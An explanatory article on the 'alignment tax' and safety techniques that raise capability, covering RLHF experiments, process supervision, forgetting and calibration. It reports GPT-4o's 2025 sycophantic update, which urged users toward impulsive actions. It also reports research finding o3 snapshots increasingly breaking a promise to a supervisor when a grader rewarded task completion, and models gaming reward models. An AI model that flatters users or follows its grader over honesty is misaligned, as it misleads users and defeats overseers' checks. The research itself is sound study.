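# AI safety techniques that also make models more capable, and the incentives this creates

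## What it means for a safety technique to raise capability

Some techniques developed to make AI systems safer also make them more useful or more capable. The best-known example is InstructGPT, a family of language models (programs that write text in reply to a request) from OpenAI. Its predecessor, GPT-3, was trained to continue text from the internet, so it often continued a request instead of answering it. Kahn (2022) reported in *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"* that GPT-3 might respond to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old with similar requests about climate change and the Big Bang.

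In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They had 40 contractors write good answers and rank the model's own attempts, then trained the model further on both. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size about 85% of the time. InstructGPT also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs, but only when prompted to be respectful.

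In January 2022 OpenAI made these models the default for its paying customers. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes this as the first time the company used its alignment research, which aims to make models do what people intend, in a product. According to Kahn, customers who tested the new models much preferred them, even though the models did slightly worse on some academic tests. The same training had made the product a little less harmful and much easier to sell. Whether that counts as progress in safety, capability or both depends on how one defines those terms and what one compares the trained model with.

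A developer makes a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns patterns from billions or trillions of examples of text and other material (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The result is a "base model" with broad knowledge and no particular tendency to help anyone. In post-training, the developer adjusts the base model by having it imitate good examples or by rewarding some outputs and penalising others. Most safety training happens in this second stage, alongside the training that makes the model pleasant and competent to work with, and often uses the same raters and algorithm. This is one practical reason the two kinds of training are hard to separate.

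A safety intervention is a change to how a model is trained, tested or deployed whose stated purpose is to reduce harm. It still counts as one if it fails or has other effects. Capability is what someone can get a model to do by trying hard. Usefulness is how much value users get from the model in ordinary use, and it can rise while capability stays the same. A model that solves an equation only after the user rewords the question ten times has the capability but gives most users little value.

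OpenAI draws on this difference in its own reading of InstructGPT, writing that the training "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the computation and data that went into pretraining. The preference figures partly support this. When Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a carefully written prompt with worked examples, raters' preference for InstructGPT fell from 85% to 71%. A better prompt closed part of the gap with no training, as one would expect if part of the gain was in usefulness. But most of the gap remained, and one prompt is a weak test of what GPT-3 could already do. OpenAI's argument from computation is also much less safe to apply to recent models. Bengio and colleagues find that since January 2025, improvements in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use.

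The last term, differential safety progress, means an improvement in safety beyond what the accompanying gain in capability would have brought anyway. The term is needed because some safety properties improve as models become more capable, even if nobody works on them. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safetywashing* that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents but more harmful when used maliciously. They add that a system that matches human preferences may also be more capable, because people prefer intelligent assistants.

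### The alignment tax and its baseline

Researchers usually discuss the price of safety as an "alignment tax", the performance, time or money lost by making a model safe. For performance it is a subtraction:

tax = score before safety training − score after safety training

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the tax as a model's score on a set of general tests before safety training minus its score afterward. If a model scores 50 out of 100 before safety training and 66 after it, the tax is 50 − 66 = −16. A negative tax means the model did better on these tests after safety training.

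Some accounts leave no room for safety techniques that raise capability. *Alignment Tax*, a reference page on the online forum LessWrong, describes a scale from "no tax", where making a system safe doesn't reduce its performance, to "max tax", where it destroys all performance. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a September 2024 essay on the same forum, extends the scale below zero. It gives the example of GPT-4, which is far more useful and far better aligned than its base model, and expresses the hope that developers would adopt such techniques out of commercial interest alone.

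A safety technique can also add expense and delay, even if it doesn't reduce performance. Jan Leike, who co-led the InstructGPT work, separates these three kinds of tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. Leike's rough guess is that InstructGPT cost 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop, and that the first run through the whole process took about nine months. Customers still preferred the result. InstructGPT therefore had a negative tax in usability but a positive tax in money and time, so calling its tax "negative" is ambiguous without naming which tax. Leike also suggests converting performance losses into money by measuring how much extra computation the safer model needs to match the old score. If it must always write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%.

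The larger difficulty is the word "before". At least three models could supply the first number in the subtraction.

The first candidate baseline is the raw pretrained model, which gave the bonus of 16 points above. The second is a model tuned only for usefulness, called "helpful-only". *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how researchers made one from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They filtered safety-related requests and refusals out of the post-training data, then trained the model to answer every query. Suppose such a model scores 70 on the same tests, because it has had all the training in following instructions and none in declining them. Against this baseline, the safety-trained model's 66 points amount to a tax of 4. The third candidate is whatever the developer would have shipped without the technique. That might be the helpful-only model behind a crude word filter,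 which also blocks some harmless requests and lowers the score to 67.

| Baseline (all scores invented) | Baseline score | Score after safety training | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pretrained model | 50 | 66 | −16 |
| Model tuned for usefulness alone | 70 | 66 | +4 |
| What the developer would have shipped | 67 | 66 | +1 |

The right baseline depends on the purpose. Comparison with the raw model measures the effect of post-training as a whole. Comparison with the helpful-only model isolates the part that is there for safety, and comparison with the model that would have shipped otherwise measures what the technique changes in practice, though outsiders can rarely observe that model. In January 2022 the raw model was also the shipped model, because OpenAI was already selling GPT-3, and this is much of the reason InstructGPT's gains looked so large relative to its drawbacks. Few companies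 would now sell a raw model as an assistant. Comparing GPT-4 with its base model therefore attributes the effects of all its post-training to safety training. Leike allows for this in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, which puts the usability tax well below zero relative to pretrained models but adds that content restrictions may bring a separate tax when a model refuses legitimate requests.

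Published studies do not keep the baseline fixed either. Sun and colleagues define the tax against the pretrained model but run their experiments on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the same two models and labels them "base". This is a sensible way to measure how one more round of safety training changes capability. But a positive tax in such a study does not contradict a negative one measured against a pretrained model, and readers who see only the word "base" may think it does.

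*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) comes closer to isolating one intervention. It compares models pretrained with additional text about well-behaved AI to models pretrained without it. The models with the added text scored 2 to 4 points lower on average on general tests, a small positive alignment tax, though changes in the order of the training data may account for some of it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate models, finds that studies of the alignment tax measure different aspects of the trade-off, and recommends measuring safety, fit with people's preferences and task performance together.

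### Capability as a side effect

The tax measures the change in performance but not how much safety the developer gained in return. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) plots both on one diagram, with a safety metric on one axis and general capabilities on the other. General capabilities here include accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems. Starting from model A, a researcher can raise the safety metric and leave capability unchanged, which gives model B, or raise both, which gives model C. The extra capability in C is a capabilities externality, a gain in general capability that is a side effect of safety research.

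C does better than A on both axes, but Hendrycks and Mazeika call its effect on total safety less clear than B's. A safety metric covers one property, such as how well a model notices unusual inputs, while total safety also depends on the other effects of the added capability. A more intelligent model can avoid more failures and might help people make wiser decisions, but it can also do more damage if it acts destructively or someone directs it to. Being knowledgeable and quick-witted does not make an agent honest or kind. A better result on the metric means greater safety if all else is equal, but C is also more capable than A. Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that the metric alone is not enough to determine which is safer, though they do not claim that C is more dangerous.

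An example with invented numbers shows how the diagram relates to differential safety progress. Suppose that ordinary models gain 4 points on the safety metric for every 10 points of capability, with no special effort. A technique that adds 10 points of capability and 4 of safety then makes no differential progress, because a bigger model would have delivered the same gains. If it adds 10 points of capability and 7 of safety, 3 of the safety points are differential. A type B technique that adds 3 points of safety and no capability makes the same differential progress without the capability externality. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask safety researchers to improve the balance between safety and capability, and they advise more cautious researchers to aim for type B.

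They treat training on user preferences as a likely source of externalities, because users prefer smarter models. This is in tension with OpenAI's claim that InstructGPT mostly unlocked what GPT-3 could already do. Part of the disagreement comes from how capability is measured. "Accuracy on typical tasks" is usually accuracy with an ordinary prompt, so a model that has only become easier to use will score higher and appear more capable.

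Some researchers object that certain long-term safety problems cannot be studied until models reason better, so safety work has to advance capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many neglected problems can be studied now, and that safety researchers can leave advancing capability to the rest of the field. This is reasonable, but it also implies that a safety project does little harm by advancing a capability if the rest of the field would have done so soon afterward. How bad an externality is depends on how much sooner the capability arrives, which the diagram does not show.

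### A technique and its use

All of this assumes that a technique either raises or lowers capability, and that an experiment could show which. A commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* doubts this, because the effect may depend on how developers use the technique. For example, a method might make an AI agent think through the consequences of an action before taking it. One developer could have the agent check whether the action is ethical, and another could have it check whether the action will work and what it will cost. The second use may well raise capability, while the ethical check takes a little extra time and so carries a small positive alignment tax. The commenter makes the same point about RLHF. If raters were told to reward helpfulness and ignore harmlessness, capability would probably not suffer and might improve.

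The essay's reply to the comment distinguishes two classes of technique. Some can serve either safety or capability, depending on how a developer sets them up. Others raise capability as an integral part of how they work. The reply gives RLHF as the best example of the second class, because it accounts for much of the difference between GPT-4 and its base model. The commenter compares a safety-trained model with a helpful-only one, while the reply compares it with a base model, so both can be right about the same model, as the invented scores showed.

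The InstructGPT results support the commenter's narrower point that the method does not inherently make models safer or less safe. When Ouyang and colleagues told the model to be respectful, it was less toxic than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the two were about equally toxic, and when asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced much more of it than GPT-3 because it had been trained to follow instructions. OpenAI acknowledged at the time that this could make the models more susceptible to misuse. It is therefore more prudent to judge whether a particular use of a technique, with its raters, instructions and data, helps or harms safety than to judge the technique itself.

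Another commenter on the essay argued that even if safety work makes AI more useful on average, the easiest safe version of a very powerful system may still be harder to build than the easiest dangerous one. This could be true even if safety techniques have a negative tax on today's models.

### Kinds of evidence

In a training experiment, researchers change one thing about a model and measure it again. This can show whether the change raised or lowered capability, and by how much, for one model, one set of tests and one baseline. It cannot show what a company will do with the result. Correlational studies cover more models with less control. Ren and colleagues compared scores on safety tests with a general capability score across dozens of models. Such a comparison can show that a supposed measure of safety mostly tracks capability, but not what any single technique did.

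Economic models predict how a developer would respond if safety became cheaper or more profitable, but their conclusions depend on what they assume about competition and customers. The record of what developers adopted is evidence of real behaviour, but many things change at once. Leike observes that OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 launched with tighter restrictions than its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which were then more widely adopted, but cautions that the products also differed in other ways. The practice of researchers and funders shows how the people who choose projects handle the overlap between safety and capability. In the survey behind *The case for a negative alignment tax*, about 65% of the more than one hundred grant-funded alignment researchers disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals. This is evidence of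 what they believe and will work on, but only weak evidence about whether they are right.

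## Experiments on training with human feedback

Most early training experiments on safety techniques concern RLHF. Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games, then on models that summarise text. By 2022 OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic were both using it to build general-purpose assistants.

### How the training works

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in three steps. First, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.

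In the second step, contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers to each of about 33,000 requests. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36. The researchers used the pairs to train a separate "reward model", which reads a request and an answer and returns a score, r. For each pair, training reduces this loss:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

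Here x is the request, y_w is the answer the contractor preferred, and y_l is the other one. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the gap between the two scores into a predicted probability that a person prefers y_w. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 1 gives 73%. If the reward model scores one answer a point higher, the loss is 0.31 when the contractor preferred that answer and 1.31 when the contractor preferred the other.

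The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The reward model predicted their choices with 72% accuracy, or 70% for contractors whose ratings were not in its training data. It was therefore about as accurate as such noisy ratings allowed.

In the third step, the model answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The full objective, which the algorithm maximises, is:

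objective = E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(x′) ]

E stands for an average, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y, and π₀(y|x) is that probability before reinforcement learning began. The term with β penalizes the model for drifting from that starting point. Without it, the model could move toward strange answers that the reward model overrates because they are unlike any in its training data. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02, so an answer that has become 100 times more likely loses about 0.09 points of reward. The last term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text, x′, from the pretraining data. The researchers added it to repair damage that the rest of the training caused, and plain RLHF leaves it out.

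As training goes on, each further gain in reward requires more drift. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that for much of training the gain in reward is roughly proportional to the square root of the drift (measured as the average of the log ratio above). Doubling the gain therefore takes about four times the drift. If side effects grow with drift, a gain late in training adds more of them than a gain of the same size early on.

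These formulas account for safety only to the extent that raters reward it. OpenAI told its contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user when they ranked answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness when they evaluated the finished models. InstructGPT was therefore more of an effort to make models helpful than its place in the history of alignment suggests.

### Preferences rose and benchmarks fell

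In the InstructGPT paper, raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) to those of the larger GPT-3, which has 175 billion. A second group of raters, who had produced none of the training data, favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate. The requests came mostly from customers of earlier InstructGPT models, which may have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results changed little on requests that customers had written for GPT-3 itself.

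On standard academic tests, the same training did harm. These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models, where "with examples" means that the prompt included some solved problems:

| Test | GPT-3 | Plain RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2), with examples | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| The same, without examples | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP), with examples | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
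| The same, without examples | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation, with examples | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag), with examples | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| Judging whether a text implies a claim (RTE), with examples | 61.4 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

Mixing in pretraining text eliminated the decline on SQuADv2 when the prompt included examples, and most of the decline in translation, but it did little for DROP scores when the prompt had no examples. Raters liked the resulting models about as much as those trained without the added text. In tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, even raising the drift penalty's coefficient, β, to 100 times its usual value did not restore the scores, and it sharply reduced the reward.

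This repair, mixing pretraining text into RLHF, doubled the training time and had an uneven effect on truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of answers that were both true and informative was 25% for GPT-3, 75% after plain RLHF and 69% with pretraining text mixed in. The mixture lowered the share from 59% to 32% when the prompt told the models to decline if unsure, but raised it from 38% to 49% with a third prompt.

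The lower scores in the table may overstate how much ability the models lost. SQuADv2 and DROP are scored by how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, so a model that has learned to reply in full sentences can lose points while understanding the passage just as well. Bai and colleagues similarly warn that reinforcement learning narrows the range of outputs a model is likely to produce, which may exclude the format a rigid test requires. The tests also matched customers' needs poorly. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of requests, and classification and question answering about 18%, so a user could reasonably prefer the model with the lower scores.

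### Small models paid and large ones gained

Anthropic's first experiment on the alignment tax used a prompt instead of human feedback. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) gave a raw language model a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. They also trained models to behave as if the prompt were there, a shortcut they call context distillation. They tested models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, comparing each with the same model without the prompt.

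On two tests of writing Python code, the prompt lowered the smaller models' scores but raised those of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly lowered scores at every size, though changes in the test's formatting had a much larger effect.

Larger models wrote more toxic text without the prompt, according to an automatic detector. The prompt reduced toxicity, and when requests were toxic, it did so more in larger models. This looks like differential safety progress, since greater capability alone would have increased measured toxicity. However, such detectors have known biases, and Askell and colleagues note that methods aimed specifically at toxicity can reduce it much further.

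Bai and colleagues then applied RLHF to models of the same sizes. For one set of comparisons, crowdworkers asked the model for help and chose the more helpful answer. For the other, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and marked the more harmful answer, which the training then penalised. Small models again did considerably worse on general tests after training, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better when the prompt had no examples and as well as before when it had some. The researchers' answer to whether alignment training compromises the capabilities of large models is "an almost-categorical no".

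The evidence doesn't support such a broad answer. Anthropic's tests covered general knowledge, common sense, trivia and story completion, but not translation or the kind of reading comprehension on which InstructGPT's scores fell most. Model size can't explain the difference, because the InstructGPT model whose scores fell was more than three times as large as Anthropic's largest model. Even on HellaSwag, which both teams used, plain RLHF lowered the score of OpenAI's model and raised the scores of Anthropic's large models.

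OpenAI began by training on written answers, while Anthropic went straight from context distillation to reinforcement learning. A version of GPT-3 trained only to imitate the written answers scored 74.1 on HellaSwag with examples, below the RLHF model's 75.9, so the imitation step may have lowered the score on that test. But the imitation-only version scored 35.1 in translation, above the RLHF model's 26.6, which is evidence against that explanation. Neither team ran the experiment that would settle the question. Bai and colleagues also mention a possible explanation besides size for the small models' losses, which is that the crowdworkers had been talking to 52-billion-parameter models, so the feedback suited large models best.

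The baseline in these tests was the raw model, so the gains include everything that training for helpfulness contributed. Another of Anthropic's experiments comes closer to the cost of harmlessness alone. The researchers trained reward models on both kinds of comparison and varied the weight λ on the second:

total loss = helpfulness loss + λ × harmlessness loss

Raising λ from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy in judging helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% in one with 52 billion. Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons or only on harmlessness comparisons did much worse than chance on the other kind, so the two goals conflict. Larger models distinguished more accurately which goal applied to a given request. This is perhaps the paper's best evidence that training for harmlessness reduces helpfulness less in larger models, though it comes from reward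 models and not from the assistants trained with them.

### Forgetting

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, used a stricter baseline. They first trained OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, to follow instructions using logs of chatbot conversations. They then applied feedback training with Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers. Their algorithm has the model write several answers to each request, keeps the one with the highest reward, trains the model on it and repeats. They measured the tax as the change in performance from the instruction-following model to the final one, which excluded any gains from learning to follow instructions.

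As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation fell steadily, while common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined. Lin and colleagues interpret the losses as forgetting, in which the training changes weights that had stored other skills. The result fits Anthropic's finding that small models become less capable after this kind of training, but it also shows that the amount of training matters. Stopping early would have improved question answering and limited the losses in reading comprehension and translation.

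Some of this loss is avoidable. If θ₀ stands for the model's weights before feedback training and θ for its weights afterward, one can simply blend the two after training is over:

blended weights = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ

with α between 0 and 1. This gave a better balance between reward and retained skills than nearly all the other remedies the researchers tried. Replaying pretraining text, OpenAI's remedy, did worse on two of three kinds of test even when they replayed four times as much text as there was feedback data. A refined version, which blends different layers in different proportions, improved Zephyr-7B-β, a model with 7 billion parameters, on every measure. Its rate of wins against GPT-4's answers rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, its reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2.

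When an adjustment that takes little compute after training improves both approval and general skills, the original model could have been better at both, and part of its measured alignment tax came from poor training. A published figure for the tax therefore applies to one training recipe, and a better recipe may lower it. But Lin and colleagues did not eliminate the tax, and their results don't show how much harmlessness the blended models keep, since the Zephyr comparison measured only which answers a judge preferred.

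### Rewarding each step of the reasoning

RLHF as OpenAI and Anthropic first practised it rewards whole answers. In *process supervision*, people instead mark each step of the model's reasoning as right or wrong. *Outcome supervision* rewards only the final result, so a model can get full credit for a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) argues that process supervision is safer because it rewards reasoning that people endorse and can check more easily. The paper also concludes that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also performs better.

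The experiment used models built on GPT-4 and a set of difficult mathematics problems called MATH. Contractors labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. The researchers used these labels to train a reward model that estimates the probability that each step is correct. A solution's score is the product of these probabilities. For example, a solution whose three steps have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 scores 0.405, mostly because of the one doubtful step. The researchers trained a second reward model only on whether final answers were correct.

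A fixed model generated up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and the process-based and outcome-based reward models each picked the solution they scored highest. The process-based model's picks were correct 78.2% of the time, and they were correct more often than the outcome-based model's at every number of solutions tried. On recent exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, which the models could not have seen in training, the process-based model scored 72.9% and the outcome-based model 63.8%.

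The two large reward models were trained on different solutions, so differences in their performance could not be attributed to the type of label alone. The researchers therefore ran a smaller experiment in which every reward model was trained on the same solutions and only the type of label differed. To save money, they used the large process-based model instead of people to label the solutions. Process supervision again performed better at every quantity of data.

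The performance claim is therefore well supported for choosing among solutions to mathematics problems, but calling the result a negative alignment tax would require more evidence. The baseline was outcome supervision, so the result shows that one way of training a reward model beats another, not that making a model safer improves it. The experiment also measured only correct final answers, not safety. The case for greater safety rests on argument and on earlier work by Uesato and colleagues, who found that process supervision reduces faulty reasoning behind correct answers. On grade-school problems, that work found no difference in final accuracy between process and outcome supervision. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to the smaller amount of supervision, and their own curves are consistent with that explanation.

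In "Let's Verify Step by Step", feedback on individual steps cost more than feedback on final answers, because the researchers had to pay contractors to mark the steps, while a computer can check final answers to MATH problems for free. The researchers never used either reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions, which is where a difference in safety would matter most. They say it is unknown how far the result extends beyond mathematics. The paper does show a capability gain from a technique with a plausible safety benefit, and the researchers published all 800,000 labels, so other developers could get the same gain.

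### Ability added or brought out

Whether these gains are capabilities externalities depends partly on whether training gave the models new abilities or made existing ones easier to elicit. Three kinds of comparison provide evidence on this question.

The simplest test is to see what a model can do with a prompt alone. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so it can only bring out what the model could already do with the information in the prompt. Askell and colleagues found that a prompt made small models worse at coding and large ones better, and Bai and colleagues later found the same pattern with RLHF. Bai and colleagues also compared the two methods directly by applying RLHF to models specialised in Python, using conversations that contained almost no code. The large models improved at programming, but a base model did slightly better still when its prompt included a couple of code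 examples. Anthropic's large RLHF models also lost their advantage on general tests once the prompt contained worked examples.

A second comparison lets the model try a problem many times and counts it as solved if any attempt succeeds. If the untrained model catches up when it has enough attempts, training has mainly made success more frequent. Bai and colleagues found that their largest model stayed ahead after RLHF even with 100 attempts per problem. The better explanation is still that the ability was there before training, because a prompt alone closed the gap on the same test. The untrained model in this comparison had no prompt and may have misinterpreted the task in the same way every time.

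The third is to hold the model fixed, as Lightman and colleagues did. The unchanged generator had already written every correct solution that their reward model selected, sometimes to problems the generator solved only a few percent of the time. With hundreds of attempts and a reward model to choose among them, the system was far more capable than the generator answering once. Only the reward model, which learned to spot mistakes, may have learned something new.

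These results support OpenAI's claim that early feedback training mostly "unlocked" capabilities the models already had. But the evidence covers models from 2021 to 2023, a modest amount of training, and tests that people could easily grade, so it does not show what today's much heavier post-training adds.

Training that adds no new capabilities can still affect safety by making existing ones easier to use. In one example from the InstructGPT paper, the models were asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 continued with a list of similar questions, while InstructGPT suggested targeting quiet aisles, switching bar codes and bribing an employee. A skilled user might have extracted the same advice from GPT-3, but after the training an unskilled user could get it too. Ouyang and colleagues chose the request to illustrate the problem, but training can make other harmful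 advice easier to get in the same way.

### When approval rises and safety falls

A reward model approximates raters' judgments, which in turn approximate what is good for users and everyone else. Training can exploit errors in either approximation. Bai and colleagues demonstrated the first problem by splitting their comparisons in half, training one reward model on each half, and then training an assistant to score well on only the first. The two reward models gave the assistant similar scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model's scores were consistently higher than the second's, so part of the apparent improvement came from quirks of the first model. Larger reward models were more robust to this problem.

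In the second case, the people themselves approve of the wrong thing. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions, and acknowledges risks to mental health. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

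Part of the cause was a reward signal OpenAI had added, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company wrote, in passages quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that the changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. The programmer Simon Willison reproduces OpenAI's early assessment that each change had looked beneficial on its own but that the combination may have made the model more sycophantic.

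Before the release, some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but nobody had told them to look for sycophancy, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The developer launched the update because users in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups, rated it well, so it was an improvement as measured by user approval.

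This was an accident, not an experiment. Several things changed at once, and there is little evidence beyond the developer's own account. Still, it shows in a real product that a reward based on users' reactions can displace one that had been protecting them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the general pattern as a model exploiting "quirks in the human evaluators" to look better without being better. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* announced remedies that included giving more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should help more with flattery that users come to regret than with flattery they continue to enjoy.

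A model may also learn to do whatever its grader, human or automatic, rewards. This is hard to detect, because a model that follows its grader behaves identically to one that does what its developers intend as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to distinguish the two. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, made two copies of a model and trained them further on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other's said the reverse. Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The size of the difference in their behaviour shows how much the model follows its grader.

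They applied this to snapshots of OpenAI's o3, taken during a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. The share of cases in which each copy broke its promise was as follows:

| Snapshot of o3 | Told that the grader rewards completing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

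To check whether the later model had simply become more responsive to documents of any kind, the researchers ran similar tests with harmless preferences about coding style, and included conflicts between users and the company's leadership with no grader involved. Across 14 coding tests, the grader's preferences tended to influence the model more as training went on, while its leaning between other parties changed comparatively little. The strength of the trend varied by test. In a separate experiment on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, a version trained to cheat on tests shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

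Højmark and colleagues studied a run that used an automatic grader rather than human feedback, and its snapshots are not the o3 that OpenAI released. But RLHF has the same structure, with a reward model as the grader, and the snapshots show that optimising hard against a grader can change what a model responds to as well as how well it performs. This makes the alignment tax harder to measure. A model that follows its grader may do well on a safety test because the test resembles grading, so the safety gain meant to justify the tax may not carry over to situations where nobody is checking.

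More of the usual safety training may not solve this. The standard remedy for a model that has learned the wrong goal is to add training situations in which the right and wrong goals lead to different behaviour. But a model that correctly predicts what its grader wants will earn full reward in those situations too, so the training will not penalise it.

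## Experiments on calibration and hallucination

Training a model on final answers alone, as in outcome supervision, can make it more accurate but make its confidence a less reliable sign of which answers are wrong. Researchers call a confident, plausible falsehood from a language model a hallucination. A model that expressed low confidence in its doubtful answers would still make mistakes, but people could see which answers to check. Calibration measures how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and therefore how far people could rely on that confidence.

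### Measuring calibration

A model's confidence can be the probability it assigns to an answer, or a number it writes beside the answer when asked for one. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) assess such numbers with two standard measures. If q is the confidence, between 0 and 1, and a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then:

Brier score = average of (q − a)²

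For the expected calibration error (ECE), one first sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy in the group − average confidence in the group|

Lower is better on both. Suppose a model answers ten questions. It states 90% confidence on five and gets three of them right, and it states 50% on the other five and gets two right. The ECE is 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.5| = 0.20. The Brier score is (3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 + 5 × 0.25) / 10 = 0.29. Here is what happens if the model gives the same ten answers with different confidence:

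| Stated confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on the first five, 50% on the rest | 50% | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 60% on the first five, 40% on the rest | 50% | 0 | 0.24 |
| 50% on all ten | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |

The last row has a perfect ECE even though its confidence figures don't help tell good answers from bad ones. The online essay *Are language models good at making predictions* illustrates this with coin tosses. Someone who predicts heads with 50% confidence every time and someone who foresees every toss are both perfectly calibrated, but the second has a better Brier score.

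ECE can also improve just because a model becomes more accurate, so a gain in capability can be mistaken for a gain in calibration. A model that always states 95% confidence has an ECE of 0.45 if it is right half the time and 0.15 if it is right 80% of the time. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, warn that ECE may fall trivially during training as accuracy rises.

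### Accuracy, calibration and honesty

Hendrycks and Mazeika divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty, and argue that researchers who want a clear gain in safety should work on the last two. Accuracy is how often the model is right, which is close to what most people mean by capability. Calibration can improve without changing any of the model's answers, as in the table. Honesty is whether a model asserts only what it holds to be true, and they note that smarter agents are better at deceiving.

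A model may need little knowledge to be calibrated. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a small model with no knowledge of Māori, which can decline a question in Māori, while a model with some knowledge of the language has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) supports this with measurements of base models. Their calibration did not depend significantly on size, and even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated.

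Good confidence estimates can also produce better answers, so calibration isn't entirely separate from capability. Damani and colleagues had a model answer each question several times, then held a vote weighted by its stated confidence in each answer. Across seven datasets, this was more accurate than an ordinary majority vote. Anyone with enough compute to run the model repeatedly can therefore turn calibration into a small gain in capability.

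### What post-training did to calibration

The best-known evidence that safety training can damage calibration comes from GPT-4. Before post-training, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model was highly calibrated on a set of multiple-choice questions. The probability it gave to options A to D generally matched how often they were correct. After post-training, which included RLHF, the match was significantly worse. The two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of the exams OpenAI tried, so the alignment tax there was about zero. The post-trained version did much better on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions.

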